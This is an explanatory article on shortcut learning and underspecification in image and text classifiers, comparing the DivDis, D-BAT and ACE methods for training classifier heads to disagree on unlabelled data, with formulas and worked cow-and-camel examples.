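# Training classifier heads to learn different features, and whether the separation generalises

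## Why labelled data can leave the concept undecided

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into categories. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained by supervised learning, in which people label a collection of examples and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its predictions match the labels. The labels are usually the only description of the task used in training, and sometimes that description is incomplete because two different rules produce the same label on every training example. A network that learns the wrong rule will then pass its tests but fail when conditions change.

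One remedy is to train several classifiers to fit the same labels while pushing them towards different features of the input. The engineers then pick the classifier that has learned the concept they intended.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the problem with cows and camels. Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. One classifier could sort the pictures by animal and another by background. Both would label every training picture correctly, and they would disagree only on pictures such as a cow in the desert. The same problem occurs in medicine. Many chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier trained on them can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It then does worse on the untreated patients it was meant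 for.

### Terms

The source data are the labelled photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which every classifier must label correctly. The target data are unlabelled photographs from a new setting, where some cows stand on sand and some camels on grass. The intended concept is the rule the labellers meant, here the animal. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the source data but not elsewhere, here the background. Nothing in the image files marks which feature is the concept and which is the shortcut. If a geographer had labelled the same photographs "pasture" and "desert", the background would be the concept and the animal would be the shortcut.

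A head is an output layer that makes its own predictions. Several heads can share one network body, which turns the image into internal features that each head weighs differently. Some methods use separate networks instead.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes complete from incomplete correlation. The correlation is complete when the shortcut and the intended concept agree on every labelled example, and incomplete when the source data contain a few exceptions, such as a handful of labelled cows on sand. Most earlier work on shortcuts dealt with incomplete correlation, usually by giving the exceptions more weight in training. This method can't be used when the correlation is complete, because there are no exceptions to weight.

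Two quantities describe what happens on the target data. Suppose 100 target photographs divide as follows.

| Photograph | Number | Animal classifier | Background classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 40 | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | 35 | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | 15 | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | 10 | camel | cow |

The mix rate is the share of target data on which the intended concept and the shortcut give different labels, here 25 in 100. For two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$, it is $r = P(C_1(x) \neq C_2(x))$, with $x$ drawn from the target data. With more than two concepts, Daniels and colleagues count every example on which at least two concepts differ. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines a "spurious ratio" as the share of examples on which the true rule and the spurious rule agree, so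 for two concepts the mix rate is one minus the spurious ratio. If the spurious ratio on the target data is 1, the mix rate is 0 and the data can't help tell the rules apart. The "mix ratio" of Lee and colleagues instead measures how far the source data depart from complete correlation.

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any group, where each group is one combination of concept and shortcut values. Here the groups are the four rows of the table. The background classifier is right on 75 of the 100 photographs, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it gets every cow on sand wrong.

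### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that score equally well on held-out data. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, where many solutions satisfy the system equally well.

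The standard check on a classifier is to test it on held-out data, which are labelled examples that engineers set aside at random before training. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, so does every cow in the held-out portion, and both classifiers score 100%, so the check cannot distinguish them. Lee and colleagues formalise this by defining the near-optimal set at level $\varepsilon$ as every available function $f$ with $L(f) \leq \varepsilon$, where $L(f)$ is the function's average error on the source distribution. For small $\varepsilon$, any two members make nearly identical predictions on source data, so no quantity of source data separates them. Under complete correlation, lowering $\varepsilon$ does not exclude the background classifier, which belongs to the set even at $\varepsilon = 0$.

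Not every shortcut problem has this form. D'Amour and colleagues contrast it with what they call structural failure, as in a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that the rest of the image lacks, in which case a classifier that ignores them will be less accurate on the source data. In the cows and camels example, a classifier can avoid the shortcut without losing accuracy, but ordinary training does not particularly favour such a classifier. The distinction matters for any method that requires every head to fit the labels, because a head that ignored the ink would fail that requirement.

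The problem is also common in practice. D'Amour and colleagues retrained production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters. Held-out accuracy stayed level, but performance on tests of specific behaviour varied between runs.

### Simplicity bias

Training often strongly favours one of the two classifiers, so an engineer can't count on getting an animal classifier by training several times, as they could if both were equally likely. Trained networks tend to rely on the easiest predictive feature and ignore the others, which is called simplicity bias.

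In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined "easy" precisely for artificial data. A feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. They then built images that combine an easy feature with a clearly harder one, by stacking a handwritten digit from MNIST on a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck. To find out which half a trained network used, they shuffled that half among the test images, which breaks its link with the label, and measured how well the network still ranked the two classes (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Shuffling the photographs left the score at 1.0 for all four network designs they tried, while shuffling the digits lowered it to about 0.5.

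The networks could learn the photographs. One of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when Shah and colleagues trained it on the cars and trucks alone. Even on artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all fully predictive, the network used only the simple one. The bias persisted even when it lowered accuracy on the source distribution. Given a simple feature that predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and several complex features that always did, the networks still used the simple one and scored about 95%.

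Ordinary training, which minimises average error on the labelled data, gives chance performance for anyone who wants the photograph classifier. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) applied it to similar stacked images, then tested on images where the digit was random. Accuracy was 50.0% with two classes. In a separate test on ten classes of coloured digits, with colour as the shortcut, accuracy was 12.3%.

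The usual explanation for this behaviour, given in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), is that gradient-based training favours the features that are easiest to optimise. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) offers a more general one. It treats learning as compression, where the total length to minimise is the length of the rule plus the length of whatever is needed to recover the labels given the rule. A complex rule is preferred only if it saves more on the labels than it adds in its own length. Under complete correlation it saves nothing, because the simple rule already gets every label right, so on this account a thousand more cows on grass should make no difference. But the background rule gets labelled cows on sand wrong, and correcting each error adds to its total length. With enough of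 these examples, the animal rule has the shorter total.

For incomplete correlation, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition that is easy to work through. In its toy model the input has two numbers, one carrying the intended concept with strength $\beta_c$ and the other carrying the shortcut with strength $\beta_s$. The shortcut agrees with the label on a fraction $\alpha$ of examples. The simplicity-bias condition is

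$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, so the left side is the shortcut's strength reduced to account for disagreements. If the two agree on 95% of examples, the factor is 0.9, and the shortcut needs to be about 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature. If they agree on 75%, it needs to be more than twice as strong. Under complete correlation, any advantage is enough. In experiments on synthetic data, a trained linear model's behaviour changed where the condition predicted.

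Shah and colleagues hypothesise that shortcuts tend to be simple. This is plausible for grass and sand, which differ in colour and texture all over the image. But when the intended concept is the easier feature to learn, simplicity bias helps the engineer.

### Why an ordinary ensemble repeats itself

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks. In an ordinary ensemble, the networks differ only in their random seeds. If they all have the same bias, they will mostly learn the same feature, and none may learn to recognise the animal.

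Shah and colleagues tested this with a simple feature that was uninformative on half the examples, alongside complex features that were always right. Every network relied on the simple feature, so they all made mistakes on the same examples. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks scored 75%, the same as a single network. When all the features were equally simple, different seeds led to different features, and an ensemble of ten improved accuracy by roughly 20%. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained a network on tiny coloured images that two rules classified equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network consistently learned the corner rule across random restarts.

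These results fit with the seed-to-seed variation that D'Amour and colleagues reported. Changing the seed does change what a network learns, especially where no feature is clearly the easiest, but nobody controls how. Different seeds may also produce models that all learn the same mixture of features. On a small artificial task with three input dimensions, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained models all used a roughly equal blend of the three, so no model isolated any one of them.

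### Training heads that differ, then choosing one

The alternative is to make disagreement between heads part of the training objective. Engineers first train a set of heads to agree on the source data and differ elsewhere, usually on unlabelled target data. If this works, one head learns to classify the animal and another the background. The engineers then use extra information to choose one head.

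The extra information is needed because nothing in the first stage determines whether the concept is the animal or the background. Both heads fit the source labels perfectly, and the target photographs have no labels. The heads' disagreement over a photograph of a cow in the desert reveals the ambiguity, and a label for that photograph would resolve it. Labelling another cow on grass wouldn't help, because both heads already agree about it. A person could also choose between the heads without any target label by inspecting which part of the image each one relies on.

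If no head has learned the intended concept, choosing among the heads cannot make up for it, as Benoit and colleagues point out. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this with a set of bird photographs in which, in the source data, waterbirds always appear over water and landbirds over land. An ordinary ensemble of two reached 34.8% worst-group accuracy. Using target labels to pick the better of its two members raised this only to 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for two heads trained to disagree.

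The first stage depends just as heavily on the unlabelled data. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes images made of two identical digits, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of a zero is also enough to classify the image, as are hundreds of other fragments. Which features are worth separating depends on which ones appear separately in the unlabelled images. If those images pair a zero with a one, the useful division is between top and bottom, but if they recombine left and right halves of digits, a different division is useful.

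### Where the idea came from

Ross and colleagues proposed an early method for training models to rely on different features in 2017. They trained one network, identified the parts of each input to which it was most sensitive, and trained the next network with a penalty for using those parts. They repeated this until accuracy fell or the identified parts stopped changing. A domain expert would then inspect the models and choose the one that relied on the most sensible features.

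Armstrong came to the problem through AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. His term "model splintering", which Daniels and colleagues trace to a 2020 post, describes what happens when the concepts behind a system's goals break down in a new situation. "Concept extrapolation" is the task of extending those concepts to the new situation. Speaking to AXRP, he gave the example of energy, which physicists had to redefine after relativity, though the new concept clearly continues the old one. Extending the concept of a car to one in an unfamiliar colour is an easy case of the same task.

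The two methods that set the pattern for later work appeared in February 2022. Lee, Yao and Finn at Stanford published DivDis, which pushes the heads to make statistically independent predictions on target data. Pagliardini and colleagues, most of them at EPFL in Switzerland, published D-BAT, which pushes the heads to disagree outright. Each group describes the other's work as parallel to its own. Armstrong also co-authored ACE, the 2025 method of Daniels and colleagues, which pushes the heads to disagree on only part of the target data, based on an assumed minimum mix rate.

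## Training heads to disagree on unlabelled data

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all train their heads on a sum of losses. One loss penalises heads for mislabelling the source data, and another, the disagreement loss, penalises them for agreeing on the target data. A weight sets how much the disagreement loss counts. The three methods define disagreement differently, and the definition largely determines whether the heads can share a network body and train at the same time.

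All three use the same loss on source data, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a head gives to the correct label. A head that is 90% confident that a cow is a cow has a loss of 0.11, and one that is 10% confident has a loss of 2.30. In the formulas below, $p_i(c \mid x)$ is the probability that head $i$ gives to class $c$ for input $x$.

### DivDis: statistically independent heads

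Lee and colleagues put several heads, usually two, on one network body. At each training step the network processes one batch of source data and one batch of target data, and the optimiser adjusts the body and all the heads together to reduce

$$\sum_i L_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy of each head on the source data. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the target data, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

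$$L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{a,b} P_{ij}(a,b) \log \frac{P_{ij}(a,b)}{P_i(a)\,P_j(b)}.$$

Here $P_i(a)$ is the share of target data that head $i$ assigns to class $a$, and $P_{ij}(a,b)$ is the share that head $i$ assigns to $a$ while head $j$ assigns it to $b$. If the two heads are statistically independent, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. The training code estimates $P_i(a)$ by averaging head $i$'s probability $p_i(a \mid x)$ over a batch, and $P_{ij}(a,b)$ by averaging the product $p_i(a \mid x)\,p_j(b \mid x)$.

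It would be simpler to reward the heads for giving opposite answers, but Lee and colleagues point out a problem with that. Take a head that classifies the animal correctly, and a second head that matches it on the source data but gives the exact opposite answer on every target photograph. The two disagree completely on the target data, yet both rely on the animal. Mutual information exposes this, because anyone who knows one head's answer can work out the other's. The 100 target photographs from the previous section show the difference:

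| Pair of heads | Disagreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Animal head and an exact copy | 0% | 0.69 |
| Animal head and its exact inverse | 100% | 0.69 |
| Animal head and background head | 25% | 0.13 |
| Animal head and an unrelated even split | 50% | 0 |

The inverse scores as badly as the copy. The animal and background heads score much better, but their score is not zero because the animal and the background are still correlated in these photographs.

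Pagliardini and colleagues object that minimising mutual information can also rule out the right pair of classifiers. In their example, the source data are points on a plane, with one class in the bottom right quadrant and the other in the top left, so a vertical or a horizontal boundary separates the classes perfectly. They placed the target points only in the other two quadrants, where the vertical and horizontal classifiers always give opposite answers. The mutual information between the two is therefore at its maximum, even though each uses a different coordinate. With the horizontal classifier fixed, maximising disagreement selected the vertical classifier, but minimising mutual information selected a diagonal one that mixes both coordinates.

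The objection is correct for those target points. But in Lee and colleagues' version of the task, the target points fill all four quadrants, so the vertical and horizontal classifiers agree on half of the points and their mutual information is zero. The mix rate determines which of the two losses favours the right pair.

Pagliardini and colleagues also object on practical grounds that a small batch gives a poor estimate of mutual information, which is a property of a whole dataset. Their own loss is a sum over single examples, so it avoids this problem. The difference matters most for large models, when only a few examples fit in memory. Daniels and colleagues worked around the memory limit in their language-model experiments by first running the whole batch through the network without computing gradients. They then recomputed it piece by piece with gradients, substituting each piece into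 the stored outputs. They needed this for ACE too, because ACE ranks the examples in a batch against one another.

The third term in the DivDis objective prevents a degenerate solution. A head that calls every target photograph a cow has zero mutual information with any other head, because a constant answer reveals nothing. Such a head can still be right on the source data if the network can tell the two sets of photographs apart. The term penalises a head whose overall class proportions on the target data depart from proportions $q$ that the engineers choose in advance:

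$$L_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = \sum_a P_i(a) \log \frac{P_i(a)}{q(a)}.$$

If they expect cows and camels to be about as common as in the source data, they can use the source proportions. Lee and colleagues treat the term as optional. In their tests on six tasks with complete correlation, adding it raised worst-group accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points on four tasks and lowered it by less than one point on the other two.

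The heads take time to separate. On the plane task, cross-entropy fell for about the first 100 steps while the mutual information between the heads rose. At that stage, both heads had boundaries close to the one that ordinary training finds. Mutual information then fell and the boundaries moved apart. An engineer who stops training when source accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the heads have separated.

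The heads are single layers, so adding more of them adds few parameters. In one small network, going from two heads to four increased the number of parameters from 3,428 to 3,496. The number of heads needs to suit the data. On images tiled from four small pictures, each of which predicted the label, two heads did worse than four on every feature. With too many heads, some can learn combinations of the features. When Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on the plane task, the heads covered the whole range of boundaries consistent with the labels, including the diagonal.

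### D-BAT: a second model that contradicts the first

D-BAT uses separate networks as heads and trains them one after another. Pagliardini and colleagues derive its loss from a bound on the error a classifier could make on the target data.

Let $E_T(h, h')$ be the share of target examples on which classifiers $h$ and $h'$ differ. Let $\mathcal{H}_S$ be the set of classifiers that make the fewest possible errors on the source data, which in the running example includes both the animal classifier and the background classifier. The derivation assumes that at least one member of this set also labels the target data correctly. Nobody knows which member it is, but the target error of a first classifier $h_1$ can't be larger than its greatest disagreement with any member of the set. Writing $h_T$ for the true target labels,

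$$E_T(h_1, h_T) \leq \max_{h_2 \in \mathcal{H}_S} E_T(h_1, h_2).$$

Only the left side requires target labels, so the engineers can search without them for the classifier $h_2$ that attains the maximum on the right. This classifier fits the source data as well as $h_1$ does but disagrees with $h_1$ as much as possible on the target data. If $h_1$ has learned the shortcut, $h_2$ is the alternative furthest from it. Discrepancy, a similar quantity in domain adaptation theory, takes the maximum over all classifiers. Restricting the maximum to classifiers that fit the source data gives a tighter bound when the source and target tasks are closely related.

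Two changes make this trainable. First, the method minimises a measure of agreement instead of maximising disagreement. Second, it replaces the strict requirement that $h_2$ belong to $\mathcal{H}_S$ with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second model then minimises

$$L_S(h_2) + \alpha \sum_{x \in T} A(h_1, h_2; x),$$

$$A(h_1, h_2; x) = -\log\big(p_1(0 \mid x)\,p_2(1 \mid x) + p_1(1 \mid x)\,p_2(0 \mid x)\big),$$

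where $T$ is the target data and $\alpha$ is the weight. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two labels, drawn independently from the two models' predictions, would differ. If both models are 90% confident that a photograph shows a cow, that probability is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. If the second model is instead 90% confident that it shows a camel, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20.

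The method trains the first model in the ordinary way, then freezes its parameters. The second model starts from random parameters, and each training step uses one sample of labelled source data and one of unlabelled target data. A third model would be trained to reduce its average agreement with the first two, and so on. With more than two classes, the method takes the class that one of the models predicts, groups all the others into a single class, and applies the same formula.

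The second change weakens the link to the bound. A classifier in $\mathcal{H}_S$ is not free to disagree about target photographs that look just like source photographs, such as cows on grass. With a penalty in place of the requirement, a large $\alpha$ can outweigh the labels and push the second model into errors on those photographs. Pagliardini and colleagues therefore prefer a smaller $\alpha$ when the target data resemble the source data. They also found that large networks need a smaller $\alpha$, which they attribute to large networks easily finding some way to disagree on the target data without using a new feature for the source data. They used values from 1 down to $10^{-6}$, with the lowest for tissue images from different hospitals. For their natural-image datasets, they chose $\alpha$ by accuracy on labelled validation data.

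#### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that the D-BAT objective makes the second model use a new feature. Each input has two binary features, a colour $C$ and a shape $S$, and a binary label $Y$. In the source data, $C$, $S$ and $Y$ are always equal, and both values are equally common. The first model predicts from colour alone, so $P_1(Y = 1 \mid c, s) = c$. The target inputs are split evenly between the two combinations missing from the source data. The second model that solves the D-BAT objective then predicts from shape alone, so $P_2(Y = 1 \mid c, s) = s$ (Theorem 3.1).

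The proof takes a few lines because there are only four possible inputs:

| Colour | Shape | Where it occurs | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | source | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | source | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | target | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | target | 0 | 1 |

The labels determine the second model's answers in the first two rows. In the last two, the agreement loss reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(-\log P_2(Y{=}0 \mid 1,0) - \log P_2(Y{=}1 \mid 0,1)\big),$$

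which is lowest when the second model is certain of the opposite answer to the first. The resulting column is identical to the shape column.

The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that the first model has learned one feature cleanly and that colour and shape disagree on every target example. With only four inputs, a model that uses shape is also indistinguishable from the inverse head that worried Lee and colleagues, which copies the colour on source inputs and reverses it on target inputs, because both give the same outputs on all four. On photographs these would be different classifiers, because a network could recognise target photographs by their lighting or camera and reverse its answer without learning any shapes. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that their method fails to produce different features when telling the target data from the source data is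 easier than learning a second feature.

#### Why the models train one at a time

The derivation applies equally to both models, and Pagliardini and colleagues first wrote a version that trains them together, but they found the training unstable. It sometimes worked, but it tended to produce two moderately complex classifiers and miss the simplest one. On their plane task, sequential training found the simple boundary and then a different one, whereas joint training did not find the simple boundary. This matters because the simplest feature may be the intended concept.

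Daniels and colleagues point out that sequential training has its own weakness. It works well if simplicity bias is strong, since the first model then learns only the easy feature. If the two features are about equally easy, the first model is likely to learn a blend of them, such as the diagonal boundary on the plane, and the second model then learns to disagree with that blend. Their results on bird photographs fit this explanation. When both models trained on bird labels, D-BAT classified 60.2% of birds correctly, with large variation between runs. When one model trained on background labels instead, giving the other a cleaner feature to disagree with, the figure was 89.6%.

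### ACE: confident disagreement on a selected few

DivDis and D-BAT apply a disagreement loss to all the target data, while ACE applies one only to the target examples on which the heads are already most likely to disagree. Daniels and colleagues reason that if two concepts differ on part of the target data, small initial differences between the heads can indicate which part, and training can then enlarge those differences.

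With two heads and two classes, each step works as follows.

1. For every target example in the batch, compute $p_1(0 \mid x)\,p_2(1 \mid x)$, the probability that the first head answers 0 and the second answers 1. Compute the probability of the opposite split, $p_1(1 \mid x)\,p_2(0 \mid x)$, in the same way.
2. Rank the examples by each probability and keep the top $k$ of each ranking. Call the two lists $T_{01}$ and $T_{10}$.
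3. Treat the split as if it were the true labelling of those examples. On $T_{01}$, train the first head towards 0 and the second towards 1. On $T_{10}$, do the reverse.
4. Add the usual loss on source labels, update the network, and rank again on the next batch.

The disagreement loss, before weighting, is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \big[-\log p_1(0 \mid x) - \log p_2(1 \mid x)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \big[-\log p_1(1 \mid x) - \log p_2(0 \mid x)\big].$$

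Target examples on neither list add nothing to this loss, so the heads remain free to agree about a cow on grass.

The engineers choose $k$ from a lower bound on the mix rate. If they expect the two concepts to differ on at least half of the target data, and both kinds of split to be equally common, each list holds 16 images from a batch of 64. With a bound of 0.1, each list holds 3. The bound can be lower than the true mix rate but should not exceed it, because a higher bound would fill the lists partly with examples on which the right heads should agree.

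The ranking is unreliable at the start of training. Daniels and colleagues therefore raise the bound from zero to its final value in equal steps, one after each pass through the data, so that the heads first separate on the few clearest cases. Compared with training without this schedule, it helped a great deal when the final bound was 0.5 and the true mix rate was low, but only modestly when the final bound was 0.1.

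The two kinds of split are often not equally common. In one set of celebrity portraits, where the concepts were hair colour and gender, one kind made up 49% of the target data and the other 1%. Dividing a 0.5 bound evenly would put 16 images from a batch of 64 on the rarer kind's list, although on average fewer than one belongs there. For such data, a pooled version of the method combines the two rankings and keeps the most probable splits of either kind. In tests, this version did better than separate lists on unbalanced datasets but worse on balanced ones. The method extends to more heads by making a list for every combination of answers that includes a disagreement, which gives six lists for three heads and 14 for four, but the experiments used only two heads.

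#### The push towards regions with little data

The heads are trained on fixed opposite labels, instead of directly on the probability of disagreement, because this helps move their boundaries out of clusters of photographs. Suppose the target photographs of cows on sand form a cluster in the network's internal features and one head's boundary runs through the middle of it. That head gives photographs near the boundary probabilities close to 50%. If some of them are on an ACE list, both heads incur a loss until they are confident, and the easiest way to reduce it is to move the boundary out of the cluster into a gap with few photographs. This is an old idea in semi-supervised learning (training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data), where it is called low-density separation.

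The other two losses apply less of this pressure. The diagonal boundary in the plane example cuts through the target points, yet its predictions have zero mutual information with those of the horizontal one. In D-BAT's formula, if the first model is 50% sure about an example, the probability of disagreement is one half whatever the second model predicts, so that example gives the second model no gradient.

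The argument assumes that concepts people care about have such gaps between their categories, as Daniels and colleagues state. This is plausible for cows and camels, but less so for a concept that varies continuously, such as how toxic a comment is, where there may be no gap and the push could move a boundary to an arbitrary place. Daniels and colleagues' version of the plane task replaces the evenly spread points of Lee and colleagues with four tight clusters, which satisfy the assumption by construction.

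Daniels and colleagues also credit the fixed labels with making joint training stable. When two heads train directly on their probability of disagreement, each head's update depends on the other's current prediction, which is also changing. In ACE, once the lists are drawn up, each head does ordinary supervised training for that step. ACE can therefore train both heads together on a shared body without relying on simplicity bias to give the first head a clean feature.

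### Does minimising the loss maximise disagreement?

A classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, so the number of disagreements changes only in whole steps and has no useful gradient for training. Every method of this kind therefore replaces the count with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model that minimises the surrogate also achieves the original goal.

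The goal is to maximise $\alpha$ times the model's disagreement with a reference model on target data, minus the model's errors on source data. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if any sequence of models that approaches the surrogate's best value also approaches the true objective's best value. This is a minimal requirement because it allows unlimited data and places no restriction on what the model can represent. Even under these ideal conditions, optimising a surrogate that fails it can leave the true objective short of its best value.

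They prove that two published surrogates fail when there are more than two classes. Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg proposed one in 2023 to bound a model's error on new data, and Tom Ginsberg and colleagues proposed the other that year to detect harmful changes in a model's inputs. Both fail on inputs that occur in both the source and target data. For such an input, let $r$ be its probability density in the source data divided by $\alpha$ times its density in the target data. If the reference model's answer matches the source label, the new model should agree with it when $r$ is above 1 and disagree when $r$ is below 1.

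Suppose there are ten classes and $r = 0.5$, so the model should disagree with the reference answer. The Ginsberg loss rewards the model for spreading probability evenly over the other nine classes. At the optimum, the reference answer gets a probability of 0.33 and each of the others gets 0.07, so the model still predicts the reference answer. With $K$ classes, this happens whenever $r$ is between $1/(K-1)$ and 1. For the Rosenfeld and Garg loss, the range is narrower, from $K/(2K-2)$ to 1, or roughly 0.56 to 1 with ten classes.

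The repair that Marchant and colleagues propose is the loss

$$-\log\big(1 - p(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $y$ is the reference answer. It penalises probability on $y$ and leaves the model free to distribute the rest. They give a proof that this loss, paired with cross-entropy, is consistent for any number of classes, but the proof has a gap when there are more than two. In the ten-class example, the new loss is at its lowest whenever the reference answer has a probability of one third, however the model distributes the other two thirds. If it puts them all on one class, it disagrees, as it should. If it spreads them evenly, it ends up with the same probabilities as under the Ginsberg loss and agrees. So the repair permits the right answer, which the Ginsberg loss rules out in this case, but does not guarantee it.

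The new loss found a larger disagreement than the Rosenfeld and Garg loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of dataset shift and model. In a test of shift detection on heart-disease records, with five classes and only ten target samples, it achieved an area under the detection curve of 0.908, compared with 0.821 for the Ginsberg loss (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

Marchant and colleagues do not prove that D-BAT's loss is inconsistent, although their abstract refers to "existing surrogates" in general. They discuss D-BAT as a use of the same framework and say only that its surrogate "lacks a formal consistency guarantee". If D-BAT's first model is certain of its answer $y$, its agreement loss becomes $-\log(1 - p_2(y \mid x))$, which is exactly the repaired loss. For more than two classes, this holds when the grouping uses the first model's predicted class. With two classes, the Rosenfeld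 and Garg loss and the Ginsberg loss also equal the repaired loss, and all of them are consistent. Most experiments with DivDis, D-BAT and ACE have two classes, so the inconsistency result gives little reason to doubt them. DivDis and ACE also pursue different goals from the one Marchant and colleagues analyse, since neither tries to maximise disagreement over all the target data.

### The three methods compared

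| | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement loss is lowest when | predictions are independent across the target data | answers are opposite on every target example | answers are opposite and confident on the top $k$ examples |
| Network body | shared | separate | shared |
| Order of training | together | one after another | together |
| Cost | about twice an ordinary training step | one full training run per model | two batches per step, plus the ranking |
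| Settings to tune | $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$, expected class proportions, number of heads | $\alpha$, number of models | loss weight, lower bound on the mix rate, schedule, separate or pooled lists |

The doubling for DivDis comes from the second batch, and smaller batches reduce it. D-BAT needs more computation with every model added. Pagliardini and colleagues report about two weeks of tuning and training on a V100 graphics processor for their three natural-image datasets. When Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods, they gave each D-BAT model half the batch size and half as many passes through the data, to keep total computation similar. The comparison is fair in terms of computation, but it may understate what D-BAT can do with full training runs.

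In that comparison, the best weight for the disagreement loss ranged across six datasets from 0.01 to 0.3 for D-BAT, from 1 to 8 for ACE and from 1 to 64 for DivDis, with the highest DivDis value on text. Tuning this weight without target labels is difficult. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out source data was a good guide for tuning DivDis on the standard bird photographs, which include some labelled exceptions to the shortcut. When the shortcut was completely correlated with the label, Daniels and colleagues found almost no relation between DivDis's loss on held-out source data and its errors on target data.

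## Matching the disagreement loss to the unlabelled data

Each disagreement loss is lowest when the heads disagree in a particular pattern. If the intended concept and the shortcut differ in that pattern on the target data, the loss favours the right pair of heads. Otherwise, training can push the heads away from the right pair even after they have learned it. Engineers rarely know the mix rate of their target data, because measuring it directly requires labels for both features, so it matters how badly each method does when its assumption is wrong.

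### A worked example

Suppose the target data are 100 photographs: 40 cows on grass, 40 camels on sand, 10 cows on sand and 10 camels on grass. The mix rate is 0.2. Suppose the two heads have already learned the right features, so that one classifies the animal and the other the background, each with 99% confidence. A well-matched loss would not push the heads away from this solution.

DivDis penalises the mutual information between the heads. If the heads are treated as certain, it is

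$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.25} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.19$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. (At 99% confidence it is 0.18.) Two identical heads would score 0.69, but the minimum is zero. Each head calls half of the photographs cows, so independent heads would differ on 50 photographs, and these differ on only 20. The other 30 disagreements would have to come from cows on grass and camels on sand, where both heads are already right.

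The background head can supply them by becoming less confident. If it gave the correct label a probability of only 62.5% on those 80 photographs, the estimated mutual information would be exactly zero, and its answers would still be right because 62.5% is above one half. Training on the source labels counteracts this, because the head has to label the same kinds of picture there, and the weight on the disagreement loss determines the balance between the two. It would be worse if one head switched to an unrelated feature, such as brightness, that happened to fit the source labels and split the target photographs evenly.

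D-BAT's loss is much further from its minimum. When both heads are 99% confident of the same answer, the probability that they differ is 0.0198, so the loss is 3.92. On the 20 photographs where they give opposite answers, the loss is 0.02. The average is 3.1, and nearly all of it comes from the 80 photographs on which the heads should agree. The average grows without limit as the heads become more certain. The second model could reduce it to 0.02 by reversing its answers on those 80 photographs.

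Whether it does so depends on the weight $\alpha$. Suppose the first model is certain, both losses are averages per photograph, and the second model can't tell a target cow on grass from a source one. Minimising the sum of the two losses for such pictures gives the correct label a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha(1 - r)},$$

where $r$ is the mix rate. At a mix rate of 0.2, a weight of 0.1 gives 93%, so the labels prevail. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.25, the probability falls below one half and the second model mislabels the source data. The weights that Pagliardini and colleagues used never exceeded 1, which keeps $p$ above one half at any mix rate above zero. As with Theorem 3.1, the labels give no such protection if the network can tell source photographs from target ones.

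With a lower bound of 0.2 on the mix rate, divided evenly between its two lists, ACE puts 10 photographs on each. The cows on sand fill one list and the camels on grass fill the other. Each list has an average loss of 0.02, and the remaining 80 photographs add nothing to the loss. With a bound of 0.5, each list holds 25 photographs, but only 10 of them belong there. The other 15 each have a loss of 4.62, because one head is 99% confident in the answer it is being trained not to give. The average loss per list rises to 2.8, and training pushes the heads to disagree about ordinary photographs of cows on grass.

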